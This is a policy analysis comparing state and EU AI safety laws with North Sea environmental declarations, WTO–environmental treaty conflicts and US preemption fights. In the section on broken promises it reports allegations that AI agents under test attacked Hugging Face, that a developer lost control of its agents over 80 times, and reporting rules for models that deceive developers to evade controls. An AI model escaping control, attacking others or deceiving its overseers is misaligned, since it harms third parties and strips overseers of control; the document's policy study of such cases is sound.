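CSIS compared nine texts as they stood in June 2026. Six were state laws or bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, and pending bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal Anthropic had published for legislators to use. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework and keep it up to date, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models, and take steps to reduce those risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also call for security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft.

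The nine texts are not independent judgements, because drafters of the later state bills copied earlier ones and Anthropic wrote its proposal to influence them. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that one idea has spread than that it is right. Some provisions grouped under the same heading also differ. CSIS counts publication of the safety framework as common to all nine, but the Code calls for only a published summary, and not in every case.

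On the question of what the rules apply to, CSIS found four main differences.

| | State laws and bills | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers; in Illinois and Michigan, outside auditors too; SB 1047 would have added operators of computing clusters | Developers, with light duties for firms that retrain someone else's model |
| Which models | Mostly those above 10²⁶ operations from developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue; Michigan's bill uses spending on computing | Those above 10²⁵ operations, and smaller ones that the AI Office designates |
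| Which risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes by AI with little human control; most add loss of control | These, plus wider harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights |
| How much harm | More than 50 to 100 casualties, or over $1 billion in damage | No comparable minimum; a "serious incident" can be one death, disrupted infrastructure or serious environmental harm |

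Because of the difference in model size, the European rules reached about six times as many models as of May 2026, according to public estimates by the research group Epoch AI. CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in those estimates, and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The real numbers may well be higher, because developers do not always disclose how much computing they use.

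The last row of the table somewhat exaggerates the gap, because it compares the American definition of a catastrophe with the European definition of an incident that developers must report. The state laws also have reporting rules, which can apply to much smaller events. Under the Illinois draft, a developer must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control that injures a single person. The developer would not have to report a death caused by someone's misuse of a model unless it was part of a catastrophe.

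### Whether borrowing helps

Gehring and Oberthür expect borrowing to help the borrower, but they assume that the borrower's members were persuaded, which is not quite what happened in New York. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill and accepted most of the Californian text because it needed the governor's signature. In exchange, it gave up a ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on the cost of computing, which would have covered well-funded developers with little revenue and more Chinese companies. New York also dropped the whistleblower protection in its early bill, even though California's law contained it.

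Legislators won some improvements on the Californian text, including the shorter incident-reporting deadline, a new oversight office and a requirement to describe safety measures in "detail". The amended act is weaker than the bill the legislature passed but stronger than no act, so whether the borrowing helped New York depends on what would have happened without it. City & State New York reports that Hochul at first treated her rewrite as a best offer, so a veto was quite possible but not certain.

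Copying a framework also copies its gaps. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that California's computing threshold would miss the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American ones. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so their laws would miss these models too. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as larger ones. An early version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose ways to cover developers of such models, but the final law left that out. Michigan's spending test seems designed to catch cheap models like DeepSeek's, and the AI Office can designate them individually. Some variety among the frameworks is useful because one can cover models that another misses.

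A correction would have to spread the same way the original rule did. California's technology department must report every year from 2027 on whether the thresholds need to change. If the state changes them, New York's regulator can respond with its own rules, but Illinois's agency can only recommend amendments, in reports that begin in 2029. The three laws could then have different thresholds for years.

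The most serious gap that California passed on to New York is the lack of a requirement to hire outside evaluators. California's legislature added this requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. New York ended up with the same rule, and Gluck notes that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. The EU's Code goes further by requiring outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts.

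Critics also worry that industry practice has limited how much these laws demand. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do, and those practices are not impressive. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities, and a separate rating in which the best company scored 34 percent for risk management. The New York and Massachusetts texts moved quickly towards SB 53 once it was final, which CSIS suspects was a "lock-in effect". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, links the weakening of New York's bill to pressure from the technology industry. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the result as a step towards less fragmented laws.

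Companies supplied much of the content of SB 53 through their earlier practice and lobbied over the drafts, but advocacy groups brought the bill forward. A California Legislature analysis lists three such groups as its sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

Defenders of the laws reply that only modest versions could pass. SB 1047 failed, and no later state bill in the CSIS comparison revived its shutdown duty. Neither New York's release ban nor California's outside evaluation requirement made it into the final texts. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds that mandatory transparency is the right starting point when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes a similar case for SB 53, arguing that the law should produce evidence to base stronger policies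 on, though California still needs better evaluation of models.

This reply is convincing for California, where Governor Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill, SB 1047. It is less convincing for New York, where the legislature had passed a release ban before SB 53 became law. Hochul might have vetoed the New York bill anyway, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 without a rival state law to cite. But SB 53 gave her a finished alternative, and Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, said that some in industry were presenting it as the most that any state should do.

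Illinois is the best evidence that they were wrong. Its legislators started from the same template and added an audit requirement that both earlier states had failed to enact. Anthropic supported the addition, and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed it. The audit will make it harder for developers to ignore their own safety frameworks, but it does not oblige them to write better ones.

California may now go further itself. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes a proposed Assure Act that would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. If the act passes and other states copy it, borrowing will have raised the common standard. If New York and Illinois keep to the 2025 template for several years after it passes, there will be much more reason to suspect lock-in.

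## How voluntary commitments and technical standards gain legal force

New York copied a law that was already binding in California. Nonbinding commitments can also become law, usually in two steps. First, governments or companies accept an obligation in one body. Then a second body adopts it and adds a means of enforcement that the first lacked.

Oberthür and Gehring expect that when one institution makes another's voluntary commitments binding, both become stronger if they have the same aim and the same members. Governments that have already accepted the substance of a rule have less reason to resist it in binding form. AI frameworks rarely have the same members, because a company that makes a promise has no vote on the law that enforces it. The promise can still gain legal force, but the company often keeps the power to rewrite it afterwards, which no North Sea government had over EU law.

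### The North Sea declarations

Germany convened the first International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea in Bremen in 1984. Two treaties from the 1970s, signed in Oslo and Paris, already dealt with dumping at sea and pollution from land, and the ministers did not intend to replace them. According to OSPAR's *Progress Report*, they wanted to reduce pollution from rivers and coasts "by quickly establishing further internationally binding measures", and to add a protocol on air pollution to the Paris treaty. So from the outset, the ministers meant to make political promises at the conference and have other institutions turn those promises into law.

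Ministers met again in London in 1987, The Hague in 1990, Esbjerg in 1995, Bergen in 2002 and Gothenburg in 2006. OSPAR's *North Sea Conferences* explains that this political format let them respond swiftly and concentrate on a few key issues. The best-known target, in the London declaration, was to cut the nitrogen and phosphorus reaching vulnerable parts of the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995, though no court could make a government meet it. These nutrients come largely from farms and sewage and feed algae, which use up the oxygen in the water when they decay.

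The EU's Nitrates Directive of 1991 supplied some of the legal force that the declarations lacked. It obliges member states to control nitrogen pollution from farming, and the European Commission can take governments that fail to do so to the EU's Court of Justice. The directive helped carry out the declarations, but this does not prove that the declarations led to it. *Protecting the North-East Atlantic* (Skjærseth, 2006) argues more broadly that the conferences sped up decisions in the EU and under the older treaties, through leadership, new members and different institutional arrangements. It argues that the EU and the treaty bodies then helped put the declarations into effect.

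EU law did not bind Norway or Switzerland, which were not members. Switzerland has no coast, but the Rhine carries its pollution to the North Sea, and it had endorsed the earlier commitments by 1990, according to the North Sea Conference's *Third North Sea Ministerial Declaration*. The OSPAR Convention, signed in Paris in September 1992 to replace the two older treaties, gave both countries a binding framework too. At Esbjerg in 1995, ministers wrote in the North Sea Conference's *Ministerial Declaration Of The Fourth International Conference* that the new legal frameworks had created "what is effectively a new situation".

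### What California makes enforceable

California's SB 53 similarly requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, measures to reduce that risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks from models that the developer uses only internally.

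The law requires developers to address these subjects but mostly lets them decide how. For example, a developer can set high or low thresholds for danger, and it can make little use of outside assessors as long as it describes its approach. But it must keep any specific promise it publishes.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The law excuses false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of revenue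 for any of them. Several violations could add up to more, but the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company from releasing a valuable model.

California lets a developer change its own framework, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No North Sea government, by contrast, could rewrite an EU directive by itself. Because California prohibits companies from breaking their commitments but allows them to withdraw them, the law may tempt companies to promise less.

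The same limit applies to the promise companies made in Seoul in 2024 to hold back models with intolerable risks. California can enforce that promise under SB 53 only if a company has written it into its published framework and has not since removed it.

Enforcement also requires someone to notice a breach. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI rejected the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new* (2026). Outside groups can make such accusations publicly, but SB 53 does not let them sue.

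Employees are better placed to notice when a developer breaks its commitments. California protects workers who report violations of a developer's published safety policy to the authorities, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Yearly audits begin in Illinois in 2028. Until then, the state laws give nobody outside a company a routine duty to check whether it follows its framework.

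### Broken promises under older laws

A safety promise can have legal consequences even without an AI-specific law. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, as reported in ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The case concerns an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled customers and the public about its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

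General laws of this kind also cover statements a company makes outside its formal framework, such as assurances on its website. But a state that brings a deception claim usually has to show that the statements were likely to mislead people. SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework does not depend on whether anyone believed the framework.

The complaint also shows why a company's own promises can matter where the statute is narrow. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 generally requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe. Even without such harm, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception. Many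 of the 80 cases might therefore not have to be reported. But if a developer's framework promised to contain its agents or to investigate every escape, California could penalise the developer for breaking that promise even if nobody was hurt.

### How the Code of Practice works as evidence

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. In the EU, the violation is a breach of the AI Act, and following the voluntary Code of Practice is evidence that a developer has met its duties under the Act. A signatory that departs from the Code has not automatically broken the law, but it loses some of that evidence and may have to show compliance in another way, as a company that never signed must.

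Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance. Companies can rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but the AI Office can still examine whether a particular developer has met its obligations.

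Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU ties penalties to developers' promises less directly than California does, but its fines can be much larger for a large company. A developer with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

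The 2026 amendments changed how voluntary commitments can become legally binding. Legislators removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act, reasoning that a code with so little legal effect did not need it. They also created a procedure for making an individual company's commitment binding. This procedure covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

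If the AI Office opens proceedings over such a system, the company can offer commitments to fix the problem. The AI Office can then make the commitments binding and close the case. If the company breaks them, the AI Office can reopen the case, impose a fine, or charge up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. This process resembles the North Sea case more closely than SB 53 does, because the specific promise becomes binding and the company cannot withdraw it on its own. The main difference is that the company makes its promise under threat of a penalty, while the North Sea ministers volunteered theirs.

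### What a technical standard adds

Harmonised standards offer companies more legal certainty than the Code. A European standards body writes them at the Commission's request to fill in the details of an EU law. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. Companies may still prove compliance in some other way, at greater cost and risk.

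ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide this protection by itself, because a certificate from an international standards scheme is not a finding under EU law. It also covers different things from the AI Act. Suppose a company sells software for sorting job applications, which the Act classes as high-risk. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would examine how the company runs its AI work, including who is responsible, how managers assess risks and whether they correct mistakes. The AI Act requires the software itself to be accurate and secure enough, to be trained on data that meets quality criteria, and to allow a person to oversee it. A well-run company could pass the audit and still sell software that fails these requirements.

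The AI Act requires a quality management system, so some of the work for an ISO certificate would be useful in Europe too. The certificate could also gain legal force indirectly in California. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they build national and international standards into their frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to follow ISO/IEC 42001, the Attorney General can treat a failure to do so as a breach of the framework.

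### What happened when the standards ran late

The North Sea ministers agreed on a target before it became binding, and AI developers had written frameworks before California required them. For high-risk AI, the EU instead began with a law that set general requirements, and relied on standards bodies to finish the details before those requirements took effect. The standards bodies ran late, which left companies with a start date but no agreed way to show that they complied.

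On 19 November 2025 the European Commission responded with its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to a Commission decision that standards or other support were ready. The rules for listed uses would have applied six months after that decision and the rules for products after twelve months, with a final date for each in case the decision never came. Parliament and the member states dropped the flexible start and kept only the final dates. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

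| Rules in the AI Act | Original start | Revised start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
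| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

In explaining the delay, the European Union's legislators cited late standards and also pointed out that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the law needs. Even if the standards had been finished on time, the original date would probably not have held in every member state.

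The delay will have effects long after the new dates, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. The extra 16 months give companies more time to prepare, but also more time to put systems on the market that the rules may never cover. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

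Supporters of standards can fairly reply that the law never strictly depended on them. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so companies could have shown compliance in other ways, and the Commission can issue its own "common specifications" as a substitute. The legislators also had a reasonable case for waiting, because they expected standards to reduce legal uncertainty and the cost of compliance, especially for small companies, and to prevent authorities in different countries from reading the same rule differently. A start-up, unlike a large developer, may not be able to pay lawyers to work out what "accurate enough" means.

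This reply is right about the law but less convincing about politics. Legislators could have let the requirements take effect without standards, but chose not to. Under the Commission's proposal, slow technical work could have delayed the rules until the final date. The fixed dates remove that weakness, but legislators could still postpone the rules again if the standards are unfinished in late 2027.

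The rules for general-purpose models kept to their timetable largely because they did not depend on a finished standard. The Code of Practice missed its May 2025 deadline but was finished in July, a few weeks before the duties began. It took less than a year to draft, while the standards the Commission requested in 2023 had already taken longer. A code of practice can therefore fill in the details of an AI law faster than a standard, although companies that follow it do not gain a presumption of conformity.

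The same standard may eventually have force under several EU laws. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to ask for standards that companies can use to satisfy the AI Act and product safety laws together. Machinery makers, whose AI requirements will move into a separate machinery law, can use relevant AI Act standards until that law has its own. This avoids duplicate work, but one late or badly written standard could cause problems under more than one law.

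### Industry's voice in the standards

Industry influence is a danger even when standards arrive on time. Standards committees meet over several years, and most members need an employer to pay for their time, which a large company can do more easily than a consumer group. Some of the questions they decide look technical but involve value judgements, such as how many qualified applicants hiring software may wrongly reject. If companies' employees settle such a question in a committee, the authorities must presume that any company that follows their answer complies with the law.

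Standards bodies have good reason to include those engineers, because people who build AI systems know which tests are practical and which a company could easily cheat. EU law partly offsets their influence. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation requires the European bodies to encourage participation by small businesses, consumer groups and other public-interest organisations, and provides funding for some of them. The Commission checks a standard against its request before publishing the reference. National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard they think falls short.

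Moving the decisions to a legislature would not remove industry influence either. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three more business groups as opposed unless the bill was amended. But anyone can read that list and see how each legislator voted, while it is harder for an outsider to reconstruct who changed a clause in a standards committee, and why.

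The Commission's check is probably the most useful of the European safeguards, because it lets the Commission deny a weak standard legal effect. Its value depends on officials having the expertise to recognise a weak standard and the will to reject it after years of delay. With the high-risk rules due in December 2027, they will be under pressure to accept whatever is ready.

Once a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, developers will have a strong reason to use it, because it will give them a presumption of conformity that the Code cannot. The Code normally requires outside evaluators for a new frontier model. If the standard drops that requirement without adding an equally strict check, critics of industry influence will have a good case.

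## Conflicts between frameworks with different aims

The North Sea declarations gained legal force because the ministers who made them and the EU lawmakers who came later had the same goal. When two bodies have different goals, an obligation under one makes agreement under the other harder. Suppose the members of a fisheries treaty want to refuse imports of fish caught by boats that ignore the treaty's catch limits. Fisheries officials see the refusal as a safeguard because it removes the profit from overfishing, while trade officials see it as a barrier because customs officers would treat two identical fish differently depending on who caught them. A government that has promised both to protect the fish and to keep its market open cannot fully keep both promises.

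Governments in this position want to avoid contradictory obligations, so Gehring and Oberthür expect them to try to divide the subject between the two bodies but to disagree about how. The best-documented example is the relationship between the WTO and environmental treaties.

### How trade rules restrain environmental treaties

WTO members promise to treat all their trading partners equally and not to treat imports worse than domestic goods. They also may not charge tariffs above agreed ceilings, and they generally may not limit the quantity of imports (Garg, 2026, *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*). These rules protect trade in a product regardless of the damage its production caused, while many environmental measures target that damage.

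WTO law has exceptions for measures that protect animal and plant life or conserve natural resources, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. In the 1990s the United States barred shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 WTO judges accepted that the ban served conservation but ruled against how the United States had applied it. In 2001 they accepted a revised version. Environmental trade measures can therefore be lawful, but governments can't be sure in advance that a particular measure will be.

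The uncertainty matters even if nobody sues. When environmental negotiators propose a trade ban, colleagues from the trade ministry warn that it might breach WTO law, and the negotiators weaken or drop it. Critics call this a chilling effect. According to the Wilson Center's *The WTO and MEAs* (multilateral environmental agreements), many environmentalists believed in this effect, while many businesspeople thought treaty makers paid too little attention to trade rules.

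Chilling is hard to prove because nobody records the clauses that negotiators decided not to propose. Opponents of a measure can also cite WTO law when their real concern is their exports. The talks on genetically modified organisms are valuable evidence because researchers can see both what governments wanted and what they gave up.

### The Cartagena Protocol

In 1994 governments adopted the SPS Agreement, a WTO agreement on health-related import rules. Until then, a country could ban imports of genetically modified maize as long as it also banned the home-grown kind. The agreement required scientific evidence and a risk assessment for such a ban. If the evidence was insufficient, a country could still act on the available information, but it had to seek more and review the ban within a reasonable time.

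A year later, members of the biodiversity convention began negotiating a protocol on the safety of modified organisms. Oberthür and Gehring divide what followed into two interactions. In 1999, after the talks failed to produce an agreement, Canada, Japan and the United States proposed that the WTO take up biotechnology. Developing countries successfully resisted, arguing that the convention's members were already working on the subject, so the protocol helped to keep new rules out of the WTO before it was adopted.

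WTO rules then influenced the protocol, which governments adopted in January 2000. The six countries of the Miami Group, all exporters of modified crops, argued most forcefully that it had to be compatible with WTO law. Oberthür and Gehring conclude that these countries would have opposed strict controls even without WTO rules. The rules did affect the EU and many developing countries, which wanted strong controls but softened their demands to avoid taking on contradictory obligations.

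The Cartagena Protocol requires exporters to get the importing country's consent before shipping certain modified organisms, such as seeds, and the importing country must base its decision on a scientific risk assessment. Crops for food, animal feed or processing, which make up about 90 percent of the trade, are generally exempt from this requirement. Environmental treaties normally set a minimum level of protection. The protocol also comes close to setting a maximum, because its criteria limit the restrictions that a country can justify. However, a country that bans an import as a precaution, without scientific certainty, does not have to treat the ban as provisional or look for more evidence, as it would under the SPS Agreement.

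Oberthür and Gehring compare the situation to a game called the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing so. Suppose trade-minded governments score 2 if the WTO's approach prevails and 1 if the protocol's does, environment-minded governments score the reverse, and everyone scores 0 if the rules contradict each other. Once the WTO has set its rules, an environment-minded government scores 1 by accepting them and 0 by contradicting them, so it accepts them. The body that regulates first therefore has an advantage.

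Importing countries have an advantage of their own once both sets of rules exist, because they can close their borders to modified crops and exporters can only challenge them at the WTO. The United States, Canada and Argentina did this in 2003 over the EU's slow approval of modified products. The WTO panel ruled against the EU in 2006 and declined to take the protocol into account, since the complaining countries had not joined it. Almost twenty years later, the EU was still reporting to WTO members on its compliance, according to *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), a record from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

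### Patents on genetic resources

The biodiversity convention also conflicts with TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. The convention gives each country control over the genetic resources on its territory. If a company finds a useful bacterium in a Kenyan lake, it should obtain Kenya's consent and share the benefits. TRIPS protects the inventor. Article 27.3(b) lets countries refuse patents on plants and animals but not on micro-organisms, and TRIPS doesn't require patent offices to ask where the bacterium came from. The *Discussion Paper on the World Trade Organization and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* lists Article 27.3(b) among the trade provisions relevant to environmental treaties.

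India, Brazil and other developing countries proposed at the WTO that patent applicants be required to disclose the source of genetic resources used in their inventions. Supporters of the Convention on Biological Diversity see disclosure as a safeguard that lets a country find out who is profiting from its resources, while many patent holders see it as a barrier because a mistake about a sample's origin could put a valuable patent at risk. The United States, which has not joined the convention, opposed the proposal, and the talks stalled.

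In May 2024 governments adopted a treaty with a disclosure duty in another body, the World Intellectual Property Organization. The treaty addresses the patent holders' concern by barring countries from cancelling a patent merely because the applicant failed to disclose, except in cases of fraud.

The two agreements are compatible, since a WTO member can require disclosure under its own patent law, and several do. The dispute was about whether all members should have to require it. Commercial interests largely determined the sides, with countries rich in species opposing countries whose companies hold many patents.

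### Why so few disputes reached the WTO

By 2008, no WTO dispute had arisen over carrying out any of the more than twenty environmental treaties with trade measures. This is the best evidence against pessimism about conflicts between frameworks with different aims. Gehring and Oberthür credit the treaty makers, who learned to design measures that WTO members could accept. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, restricts trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-members, but lets its members exempt a non-member that meets the protocol's limits. The WTO adapted too, as its judges and its Committee on Trade and Environment increasingly accepted well-designed treaty measures.

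The narrow claim still seems to hold in December 2026. The closest disputes have concerned measures that one government, or the EU, adopted on its own. In 2000, after Chile closed its ports to European boats that caught swordfish on the high seas, the EU took the dispute to the WTO and Chile took it to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Each had chosen the forum more likely to favour it, a practice known as forum shopping. Eckersley's *The WTO and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* describes how the dispute threatened to become a formal clash between the two systems, but the parties suspended both cases in 2001.

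Indonesia has since challenged EU limits on palm oil as a biofuel. When WTO members discussed the panel's report in February 2025, the United States, Brazil and Russia joined Indonesia in warning that European environmental measures could become trade barriers, according to Agence Europe's *Several WTO members criticise EU environmental measures that affect trade*. The European Commission amended its rules in April 2026 in response to the case, but the European Parliament objected on 8 July and stopped the amendments from taking effect as planned, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026). Such a conflict can therefore continue after a WTO ruling if a legislature sides with the environmental measure.

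The most important current case is Russia's WTO dispute over the EU's carbon border charge, which is meant to make importers pay the same carbon costs as European producers. Russia started the dispute in May 2025, and WTO members set up a panel on 25 September 2026 (Ziegler, *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme*, 2026). Russia also argues that the EU's free emission permits are an illegal export subsidy, because the EU considers how much an industry exports when deciding which industries qualify for them. EU representatives replied that both schemes comply with WTO rules, and called it remarkable that a country waging a war of aggression would invoke international law to get access to the European market (dpa-AFX, *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln*, 2026).

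No climate treaty requires the border charge, so the case does not break the record. But it makes the record less reassuring, because countries increasingly pursue treaty goals through their own laws. The absence of disputes since December 2019 is also weaker evidence than the absence before then. That month, the WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Complaints became less useful because the losing side could appeal to a body unable to hear the case.

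When few disputes reach court, it may be because governments manage conflicts well, or because environmental negotiators give way before anyone needs to sue. Zelli, Gupta and van Asselt, in *Institutional Interactions at the Crossroads*, lean towards the second explanation. In their three cases, on trade-related climate measures, forest carbon and modified organisms, they find that a preference for markets and economic efficiency dominated the outcome, although important participants contested it. The Cartagena Protocol supports both explanations, because its negotiators took a subject away from the WTO but had to accept much of the WTO's approach to do so.

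For AI, the difference between treaties and unilateral measures matters most. Governments brought WTO disputes over environmental measures that one government had adopted alone, but not over those that many had negotiated together. AI safety laws are all unilateral, so the lack of WTO disputes over environmental treaties is a poor reason to expect few disputes over these laws.

### Telling a clash of aims from other clashes

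Two authorities may want the same rule but fight over which of them writes it. Companies may accept a rule's purpose but oppose it because it costs them money. One way to separate these motives is to imagine changing one thing at a time. If the dispute would end once a single authority adopted the rule, it is about authority. If it would end once compliance cost nothing, it is about commercial interest. If one side would still see the rule as a safeguard and the other as a barrier, their aims differ, and only then does the environmental mechanism apply.

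Conflicts between frameworks usually stem from more than different aims. The Miami Group's exporters had a commercial reason to oppose the Cartagena Protocol regardless of WTO rules, and the dispute over genetic resources was also partly about money. It is therefore useful to ask how much of a conflict between AI safety frameworks would remain if their aims were the same.

### The federal government and the states

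Since 2025, the main American conflict over AI rules has been about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several ways to preempt state AI laws.

| Date | Federal step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer 2025 | House Republicans propose a 10-year ban on state AI regulation | Congress drops it |
| Early December 2025 | Second attempt in Congress | Fails |
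| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | Agencies must challenge state laws and explore withholding grants |
| March 2026 | White House sends Congress legislative recommendations | They propose a light national law that displaces existing and future state laws |
| 4 June 2026 | Two House members release a bipartisan draft | It combines federal duties with a three-year bar on state laws aimed at model development |

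An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the December order relies on lawsuits and money. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to CSIS. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California had up to $1.8 billion in federal broadband funding at stake. The order also called for model legislation that would displace state AI laws, except those on children's safety, data centres, the states' own use of AI and other subjects still to be decided. It singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The Markup named four California laws as possible targets, and SB 53 was not among them.

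Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, Illinois passed its law seven months later, and SB 53 was still in force in December 2026. The federal threat did not stop the most important state safety laws. It may have deterred legislators elsewhere from introducing bills, but there is no way to count how many.

The strongest case for the administration's position starts with the number of state laws. In 2025 alone, 27 states passed more than 70 AI laws. A company that sells one product nationwide may have to study all of them, which is a far heavier burden for a start-up than for Google. Trump argues that this burden threatens America's lead over other countries, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds start-ups, urged him to act. There is also a democratic argument that because developers offer the same models everywhere, a law passed in California in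 effect governs people in Texas who had no vote on it. Congress is also a natural body to regulate a national market with national security implications.

The states reply that Congress has not passed such a law, and that removing their rules first would leave nothing in their place. States also work as test beds, as CSIS argues, and give Congress tested text to build on. Republican-led states want to regulate AI too. Texas, Montana, Utah and Arkansas passed the most AI laws in 2025 after California. Supporters can cite polls in which about four in five Americans put safety ahead of other goals for AI, but those polls did not cover which level of government should provide it.

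The start-up argument is convincing when applied to laws on hiring or pricing software, which can reach small firms. It is much weaker against the three frontier laws, because most of their duties apply only to very large developers and the laws are already nearly uniform. Demanding uniform rules is also different from demanding light ones. If Congress enacted SB 53 word for word as the only national rule, companies would have uniformity, and any remaining objection would be to the safety duties themselves.

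By that test, the conflict over the House draft is mainly about authority, because the draft's duties on catastrophic risk, summarised in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, resemble those in the state laws. The conflict over the White House recommendations is more about aims, because they treat light regulation as a goal in itself. Even so, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for more evaluation of AI models and government testing for national security risks, which are also goals of several state bills.

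The environmental mechanism also fits poorly because Congress can overrule California. Neither the trade body nor the environmental body could overrule the other, so their negotiators had to settle on a boundary. Acting first gives the states some influence over what a federal law would say, but Congress could still displace their laws. The WTO's early start protected its rules because governments had to respect them until all WTO members agreed on a change.

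### American objections to foreign AI rules

The United States cannot displace European law, so its relationship with the EU is closer to that between two treaties. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. That August, the EU and the United States promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". President Trump then threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The joint statement did not name the AI Act, and the EU has maintained that its digital laws are not up for negotiation.

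The disagreement was still open in October 2026, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised reporting that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. Washington opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. The EU has backed a call by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety, and talks are also under way in the G7.

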